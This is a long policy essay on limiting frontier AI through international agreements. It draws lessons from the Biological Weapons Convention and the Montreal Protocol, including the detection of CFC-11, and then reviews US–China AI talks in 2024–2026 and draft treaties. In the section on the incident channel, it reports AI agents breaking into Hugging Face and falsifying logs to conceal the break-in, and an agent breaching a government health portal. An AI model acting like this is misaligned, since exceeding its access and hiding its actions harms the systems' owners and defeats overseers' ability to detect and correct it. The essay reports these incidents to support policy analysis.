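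They rate chemical and modern biological technology the same way. In both, military uses are few, civilian uses are many, and the two are hard to tell apart. Yet they place chemistry outside the dead zone, and chemical weapons have an inspectorate, so something else must explain the difference. Quantity is probably one factor, since an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent but can grow a biological one from a small sample. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that ordinary political disputes helped defeat the biological protocol, although the technology made them harder to settle.

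Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and controls on it to face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that states limit how they use AI, because harmful actions are easier to observe than software. Their forecast about controls goes beyond their evidence, because their data exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these.

Their argument is strongest against a ban on military AI that leaves civilian AI alone. Like anthrax, the same model can serve both purposes, and an inspector would have to look inside it to guess which one its owner intends. A cap on the size of training runs avoids this problem because it applies to every large run, whatever its purpose.

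Large training runs are also much easier to find than germs, because they need data centres that satellites can see and that are too big to hide in a rented laboratory. A gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for one is 12 months, though one company completed a frontier facility in about four.

Monitoring AI raises almost the same problem of exposing secrets. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not the size of the model being trained there. Daley points out that a monitor trying to measure a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise compute, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organises its research. American AI companies could raise nearly the same objections as the drug industry did in 2001.

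The United States could accept a weak ban in 1972 because it had a nuclear deterrent and did not want biological weapons. But neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it can do without frontier AI, so each would want much better evidence that the other was complying.

AI also becomes more like biology once training ends. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, and its owner can copy it as easily as a laboratory can regrow bacteria from a vial. Monitors would therefore have to detect a forbidden training run before the data centre finished it.

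## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, like the Biological Weapons Convention, covers factories that make civilian goods, but its members have mostly complied with it. They agreed first to cut and later to end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. These gases destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of these chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

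The rivals were mainly commercial. American and European chemical producers competed for the market, and then rich and developing countries argued over who would pay. The case is therefore weak evidence of what military rivals would accept, but it is the clearest example of bargaining and consultation making each other easier.

### What the parties traded

The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and its producers did not want to accept further limits while European companies kept selling. European governments at first preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left their producers room to grow. Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States had adopted rules at home before the global deal, mostly because their citizens were worried (Jehn, 2026). The big producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes. DuPont, the largest American producer,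 then pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell the substitutes.

The 1987 protocol froze each country's use of the main CFCs at its 1986 level and required a 50% cut by 1998. A country that had made more in 1986 could therefore make more later. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) finds that producers anticipated this and that world output rose before the talks as a result. A cap on AI compute based on past use would create the same incentive to increase use beforehand.

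Other terms dealt with relative position. A country could add the output of certain unfinished factories to its 1986 baseline, a concession to the Soviet Union and its five-year plan. Members of the European Community could meet their consumption limits jointly. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years.

That delay was not enough to persuade China and India to join. They wanted help to pay for substitutes, and the United States resisted creating a new fund until shortly before the parties met in London in June 1990. Chinese delegates then estimated their costs at about $40 million for the first three years, close to the UN's figure, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. The parties agreed on a fund of up to $240 million over three years, with the United States paying a quarter, according to another Los Angeles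 Times (1990) report. Of this, $80 million depended on more countries joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the fund and the promise of technology transfer with bringing them in.

Countries kept arguing about money after the Multilateral Fund was created. Sharma (1995) reported in *The phase continues* that India expected about $2 billion and had received just over $10 million. An expert panel narrowed the dispute by estimating what developing countries needed for each three-year period. According to Mantell, the panel estimated $548 million to $600 million for 2003 to 2005, while developing countries asked for $924 million. The parties settled on $573 million.

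### Why staying out became costly

The treaty required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators.

An invented example shows how this could lead a reluctant state to join. Suppose there are 101 similar states. Cutting its own CFCs costs a state 4 units and brings it 1 unit of benefit. Its trade in CFCs and related products with each other state is worth 0.1 units. Without trade limits, joining leaves the state 3 units worse off, however many others have joined, so it stays out and still benefits from their cuts.

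With trade limits, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If *k* of the other 100 states have joined, the state compares

joining: 1 − 4 + 0.1*k*

staying out: 0.1 × (100 − *k*).

The two are equal when *k* is 65. Below 65 the state prefers to stay out, and above it the state prefers to join. Each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. If a fund pays the full cost of 4, the tipping point falls to 45.

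A treaty like this can stall if too few states join at the start. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by taking effect only once countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat of a trade ban was enough, so members never had to impose one. The threat was credible because a ban would benefit members by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. A state could avoid the ban without joining if it made the same cuts as members and reported its data.

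The threat of trade limits was probably weaker against China and India, whose large home markets could support their own producers. This may be why they held out for money. Because the trade limits and the fund worked together, it is hard to say how many countries would have joined with only one of them.

### Rules that could change without a new treaty

The protocol's members meet every year. At least every four years, panels of scientists, engineers and economists report to them on the ozone layer and on which uses of the chemicals have workable substitutes. Many of the engineers came from companies that used the chemicals and knew what could replace CFCs.

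The members can then tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. Under Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), they first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Members used this power twice in five years to speed up the phase-out of CFCs in developed countries.

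| Version | Cut of at least half from 1986 | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1994 | 1996 |

Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The members have needed several amendments, partly because some substitutes also caused problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damaged ozone, though less than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced them, are powerful greenhouse gases. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 limits HFCs.

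The treaty also weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. It limits the weighted total for each group of chemicals, so a country can choose which chemicals in a group to cut first. Members can change the weights by the same procedure they use to change the limits.

Under the Montreal Protocol, consultation made bargaining easier, because each report that a substitute was ready lowered the expected cost of the next cut. The bargain also helped consultation, because developing countries had to report their use of ozone-depleting chemicals to get money from the protocol's fund.

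### Russia misses its deadline

In 1995 Russia told the treaty's other members that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The collapse of the Soviet economy had left Russian factories without the money to convert. In such cases, a committee of ten member governments examines the facts and recommends a response to the annual meeting of all members. The members can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

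That December the members supported international funding for Russia but tied it to regular progress reports. They also told Russia, over its objections, to export CFCs only to other former Soviet states. The money came mainly from the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, because Russia did not count as a developing country. Western governments also paid Russian factories to close. Production ended in late 2000, almost five years late.

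The managerial school can point to this case, since Russia lacked the means to comply and the other members helped. But those members also limited Russia's exports and could have held back the money. Because Russia faced help and pressure together, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. In 1997 the members adopted an amendment that restricts exports by any country that misses a phase-out date. This time the restrictions included used and recycled chemicals, because smugglers had passed off new chemicals as used or recycled.

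### The unexpected CFC-11

Russia had admitted its problem, but another breach was hidden and came to light only because scientists were measuring the air. By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, and governments reported almost no production. Old foam would keep leaking the gas for decades, but the amount in the atmosphere should have fallen steadily.

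Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that after 2012 it was falling only about half as fast as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%. Three other findings pointed to new production in eastern Asia:

- The difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which suggested a source in the north.
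- After 2012, air samples taken in Hawaii in autumn that were high in CFC-11 also tended to be high in industrial chemicals common in eastern Asia.
- Leaks from old foam could explain the rise only if the rate of leakage had doubled in 15 years, which was improbable.

Changes in the winds could account for up to half of the estimated increase, but not all of it.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then combined readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with computer models of how the wind had carried the gas. They traced an extra 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because many parts of the world have no station close enough.

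| CFC-11 emissions (tonnes a year) | Before the rise | During the rise | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 54,000 (2002–12) | 67,000 (2014–16) | 52,000 |
| Eastern China | 7,200 (2008–12) | about 15,000 (2014–17) | 5,000 |

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, according to NOAA (2021), the American agency whose scientists had detected the unexpected emissions. China's environment ministry had rejected the findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* The Soviet Union had similarly denied testing air-defence radars against missiles in the 1970s, and those tests also stopped.

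Publicity probably helped, but may not have been the only cause. Measurements of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already declining in 2017 and 2018, and Montzka and colleagues did not publish until May 2018. Private companies also seem to have done much of the cheating. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes the campaign group's own investigation, which found widespread illegal use among Chinese foam makers. The Chinese government could crack down on them without giving up anything it wanted for itself.

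### Why this was easier than arms control

Substitutes existed, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell them. Barrett lists this among several unusually favourable conditions, but warns that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. The treaty encouraged companies to develop substitutes by guaranteeing that the old market would close.

The harm was also shared, because a country that kept making CFCs damaged the ozone that protected its own people. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the expected benefits of acting outweighed the costs for most countries, and that some influential countries had reason to act alone. The deal was therefore shallower for the United States, in Downs and colleagues' terms, than a complete ban might suggest.

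Cheating saved the owner of an illegal foam factory some money but brought no military advantage, so the other members could tolerate a delay of about five years in discovering it. They could also detect it from air samples without entering China, and the samples revealed almost nothing else about the country. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets therefore hardly arose.

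Frontier AI has few of these advantages. No substitute offers the same military and economic benefits, and a government that cheated for five years could gain a decisive lead. Finke also contrasts the slow, roughly steady loss of ozone with the exponential pace of AI. The Vienna Convention of 1985, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, left binding limits to later talks. Finke wants an AI agreement to impose limits at once and leave only the rules for relaxing them until later.

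### Tools for a fast-changing technology

Being able to adjust a treaty without ratifying it again would suit AI well, especially since the US Senate would otherwise have to approve each change. But the Montreal timetable is too slow. Members must receive a proposal six months before the vote, and the decision normally takes effect six months after they are formally notified, so a change takes at least a year, which is longer than the American lead over China in AI. Majority voting would not help much either, because each country has a veto in an agreement between two.

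Weights would be useful for a cap on compute because the cap has to cover different chips and different kinds of training. An expert panel could update the weights as methods change. However, a weight that favoured one country's chips would reopen the bargaining over who leads. The panel would also need engineers from AI companies, which have a direct interest in how the weights are set.

Trade restrictions could help bring other countries into an agreement if Washington and Beijing had already joined it. A few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so members could restrict sales to countries that stayed outside. They could exempt non-members that showed they kept to the same limits, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. But Barrett notes that threats of trade restrictions usually become less credible as they become more severe, and a complete ban on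 chip sales would also hurt the companies that sell the chips.

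## US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Since then they have agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI, and promised to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Neither country has accepted a limit on the AI it may build. Over the same period they have bargained hard over AI chips and rare earth minerals, mostly outside the AI talks.

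### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the Geneva talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and wanted to discuss AI escaping human control. The Chinese delegates dismissed this as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the Americans sent technical experts while China sent diplomats.

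These accounts are all American, and former officials disagree about what the Chinese side was thinking. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believes that Chinese leaders found the extreme risks abstract because their companies were putting AI to use across the economy. American companies, by contrast, were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a model that can do any intellectual task a person can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI and thinks it is behind because it lacks computing power. Evidence of danger might change Beijing's position if Sullivan is right, but Beijing will probably keep asking for chips if Remler is.

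In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". Neither side gave up much, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and there was no means of checking compliance. AI could still help detect an incoming attack or advise the people deciding how to respond. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military capability for which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI.

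### How the talks resumed

The talks then lapsed, mainly because the US government lost interest. Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue them and found it unenthusiastic. That is a political opponent's account, but Vice-President JD Vance confirmed the change of attitude in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. On 19 May, after the visit, the Chinese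 foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The next round took place in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng and its trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Greer said controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines were not up for discussion. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, apparently not counting Geneva.

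The R Street Institute had already objected to Bessent's role, arguing that a finance ministry should not set technical rules for AI safety. Having trade officials run the talks also makes it easier to link AI to tariffs and minerals, which they negotiate too.

### The two September texts

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. That morning Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later Xi stood beside Trump and called for AI to be "always under human control".

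The two governments issued separate lists of results rather than a joint statement. The US list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
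|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | The two countries agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | The two sides agree to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |
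| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
| Rare earths | The two countries are still working on American concerns about shortages | No mention |

The texts on the dialogue and the channel match closely enough to suggest that officials had negotiated the wording. Each is three sentences long. Both commit the governments only to exchange views and set up a channel, and neither mentions chips.

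The disagreement over the name is mostly about Trump's preference for using "super intelligence" to refer to all AI. But the American text presents the new name as accepted by both leaders. Asked about this the same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). If the two governments describe even an agreement on terminology differently, outsiders should be careful about relying on one side's account of more important matters.

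Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He estimated the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, and said that a country in the lead does not "open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most estimates put the lead at seven or eight months.

### What the incident channel lacks

A hotline needs rules about when to use it, and the two governments have not published any. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked how the text would define an incident and who would sit at each end of the line. The September texts do not define an incident or specify who would staff the hotline.

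Recent incidents suggest what the channel would have to handle. In July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents were built with OpenAI's models and falsified logs in an apparent attempt to conceal the break-in, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents had broken into a Chinese power company's network, Washington would have had to persuade Beijing that the breach was an accident.

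For a warning to arrive in time, several things would have to go right:

1. The company has to notice the incident, which falsified logs would make harder.
2. It has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both countries first need rules that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents.
3. The government has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could be a trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.
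4. Someone with technical knowledge has to contact the other side. Triolo expects this to need dedicated staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes.
5. The other government has to decide whether to believe the warning.

A low threshold would produce many alerts about minor break-ins, while a high one might delay the warning until after the hospital has lost its computers. The texts also don't require a government to do anything more once it has sent an alert, such as stop the agents, hand over logs or answer questions.

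Each government would also have reasons to keep quiet. A government that reported a model's escape from its test environment would reveal to its rival what the model can do and how poorly its developer contained it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel suits accidents better, because an attacker has no reason to announce an attack and might use the channel to claim it was an accident.

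### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said in prepared remarks that the next summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go well beyond the exchange of views in the September texts.

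Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The White House had not released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly afterwards. News reports do not describe a separate session of the AI dialogue. However, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had taken the promised "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting, so their conversation may have been all the two governments planned.

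That week, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails, but neither government has published one.

The most significant claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then narrowed this to a rule that no "major" military operation should start without a human being involved. Such an agreement would extend the Lima statement far beyond nuclear weapons and contradict McGuire's prediction that they would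 remain the only case. But nobody has defined a major operation, and a person who approves a list of targets drawn up by a machine is "involved" only in a very weak sense. Neither government has put the agreement in writing, and the Lima statement remains the only written commitment on military AI that both have made.

### Chips, minerals and distillation

According to Roytburg, one of Xi's main requests in September was for the United States to loosen its chip controls. Bessent says the most advanced chip China can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which he calls second-tier. Trump has suggested that China might get the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. The United States would then be using chip sales to keep China a fixed distance behind. This is a form of bargaining over relative position, though Washington has so far set the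 distance alone.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened export rules on advanced chips. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips by renting time in data centres abroad. CNA reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump had put off tougher limits, saying he did not want to insult China just before arriving.

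China's strongest countermeasure is its control over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, and both governments then paused their measures under a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its controls, but China only suspended them, for about a year. American officials were still complaining of shortages in September 2026. Trump and Xi have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

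The United States has its own grievance over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models this way, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing them. ChinaTalk estimates that China would give up several months of progress if Beijing policed distillation, so Beijing could ask for chips in return. Neither government has publicly proposed that trade, which would require American companies to be able to tell whether the copying had stopped.

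### Whether to widen the lead first

McGuire wants the United States to keep talking about safety while applying "maximum pressure" through export controls. He argues that China will not accept meaningful limits while it thinks it can catch up. He sees two alternatives, easing the controls or waiting for a frightening event to change Beijing's mind, and considers both reckless.

His plan depends on compute. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, which leaves it dependent on American technology. If Washington closed the loopholes, he thinks, the American lead could grow from eight months to between 18 and 24. He predicts that this would worry Beijing enough to accept limits in return for even modest ones on the United States. He also expects Beijing to comply, because the United States would detect cheating with its superior AI and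 be able to retaliate.

Fearon's bargaining model, in which states with more to lose accept worse terms, partly supports this, as does Japan's acceptance of the 60% ratio in 1922. NATO's missiles may also have helped produce the INF Treaty, but Moscow knew from the start what it had to do to get them removed. McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks, so China could not get them lifted by agreeing to anything and could gain only American restraint.

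That is a serious weakness, because a larger lead may make Americans less willing to hold back. Trump already believes the United States is one to two years ahead, about the lead McGuire is aiming for, and he cites it as a reason not to slow down. Chan is more hopeful, concluding that this confidence makes Trump more willing to approve talks. Both may be true, since Trump would give up much less by agreeing to talks than by accepting limits. The commitment problem would also remain, because China would have to worry that a United States two years ahead could abandon the deal once it no longer needed it.

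McGuire's argument about detection is incomplete too. He writes that any agreement made today would be "impossible to verify", but does not explain how better models would reveal what is happening inside a Chinese data centre.

### The Cuban comparison

McGuire writes that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow produced "zero substantive results" until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and that the hotline and the ban on atmospheric tests followed within about nine months. He thinks Chinese leaders are sceptical of arms control partly because they have never lived through a similar crisis.

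The claim is too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union had no formal limits on their own nuclear arsenals or tests before 1963, but both had helped to found the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, after Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953. In 1959 both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions and military bases in Antarctica and allowed inspections. They also stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, much like the treaty signed a year later. The crisis probably helped the two sides to accept terms that were already available.

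American nuclear superiority did not lead to limits on missiles either. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The Soviet Union responded to the crisis by building more missiles, and by the time the two countries signed SALT I in 1972, it had more launchers than the United States.

In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet border, Chinese leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack and dispersed from Beijing. The crisis led to border talks but no nuclear agreement, so fear alone may not be enough to produce one.

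The revival of the AI talks in 2026 is a more recent test. The Los Angeles Times attributed the revival to shared alarm about Mythos and reported that the largest change was in Washington.

### Pressure and self-reliance

Pressure could also make China more determined to do without American technology. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators before the September summit that more curbs would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

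Some evidence supports them. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. But that also suggests the drive for self-reliance continues even when Washington allows sales, so relaxing the controls might not reverse it.

Self-reliance will take time in any case. If China's output doubled every year relative to America's, it would take between five and six years to catch up from McGuire's figure of 2%. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. Remler reports that leaders of top Chinese AI labs complain openly of lacking compute, and that some say they may never catch up. Their complaints are more persuasive than state media's talk of China gaining the upper hand, because admitting weakness brings the labs little prestige, though they might be hoping for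 government money. Money is also a constraint. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that Chinese companies have far less of it than their American rivals.

McGuire is therefore probably right that tighter controls could widen the lead for several years. The more immediate risk is retaliation. When Washington closed a loophole in 2025, China retaliated by restricting rare earths, which brought Washington back to negotiations within weeks, and it shelved the new rule. A campaign to close every loophole would need a way to deal with such retaliation, and McGuire does not offer one. CNA quotes an analyst who expects a bill in Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to be "a pretty big red line" for China.

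### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute supports dialogue, voluntary norms and a crisis channel, but fears that talks will drift into binding limits that only the United States obeys. Besides the Washington treaty, it cites the Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. That breach is a good argument against a ban that nobody can check, but the talks since 2024 have shown little sign of moving towards limits. Trump has publicly rejected limits, and the two governments have signed no binding agreement on AI.

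Signing nothing also has a drawback, because without an agreed text Bessent and the Chinese foreign ministry can each describe the Shenzhen meeting as they like. A short written definition of an AI incident would not slow any American company, and it would make the hotline that R Street supports more useful.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants AI arms control because American courts would enforce an agreement in the United States, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies break it. They add that China gains whenever other countries slow down, because it is behind. In their view, no inspector could catch the cheating, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email.

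McGuire distrusts Beijing just as much, but he thinks China regards arms control as a trap and will refuse real limits. He cites Chinese military strategists who call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. The record fits McGuire's view better. China has sought talks and complained about chip controls, but it has not publicly offered a bilateral cap on AI development. If it were keen to sign a cap and cheat, it would probably have offered one.

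Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors cannot police every use of a model. But they also recommend restricting China's access to the machines, factories and electricity that advanced chips need. If the United States can find and restrict these things, monitors can count them, at least for very large training runs. In discussing who gains from a slowdown, Dodge and Hochberg also overlook how much Chinese companies rely on American models.

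### Starting with shared risks

Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He and Sisson would start with dangers that neither government wants, and Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests that the two countries first discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them. In September Dario Amodei proposed a longer sequence to the UN Security Council. Countries would first ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then create a global alert system.

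This approach is appealing because neither side has to give up its position to begin. That also limits what it can achieve, as the Cold War hotline and naval talks suggest. An agreement to stop terrorists from using AI to make a virus would be valuable, but it would not settle how far either country may go in developing AI. McGuire himself told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

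Chinese officials describe their aim as cooperation between equals. At the White House, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in May that the two "leading AI powers" should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". Guo mentioned development before governance, and for Beijing development includes access to chips.

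Chinese scholars make similar points. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" in an analysis of the May summit. Wu Xinbo, a dean there, told Global Times after the Shenzhen meeting that officials should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the United States first had to deal with the friction caused by its November chip rule. These comments appeared in state media or came from state institutions, so they are better evidence of what Beijing wants others to hear than of what officials would accept in private.

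China is also building an alternative to a bilateral deal. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". If many countries see US chip controls this way, the United States will find it harder to get their help enforcing them.

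Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. They still have to complete their tariff cuts and decide what happens when the truce ends on 10 January. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thinks the chances of talks on AI safety have probably fallen since a scandal over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. She told CNA that Chinese officials can see American officials fighting over chip policy and "don't really know who they can talk to".

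## Draft agreements to limit frontier AI

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a cap on frontier AI to the other, so the detailed drafts come from American research groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, published a full treaty text in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026. Both are meant to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at every mental task. A third idea relies on states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate, so it needs no agreement.

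### What Plan A would trade

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. Plan A is a year-by-year story in which American and Chinese leaders, alarmed by how fast AI is improving, make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, the two governments start by finding the AI chips. Only a few companies can design or make them, so the governments can put inspectors in the factories and decide who may buy the output. Most chips already in use are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and customer records help trace the rest. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, gives the plan's estimate that the governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to data centres that each side may inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a ceiling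 on capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Alexander assumes that, in the worst case, a government puts the remaining 1.5%, its hidden chips, into a secret military project. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, defends this kind of estimate in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that anyone who thinks such a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the giant data centres to reach it within months.

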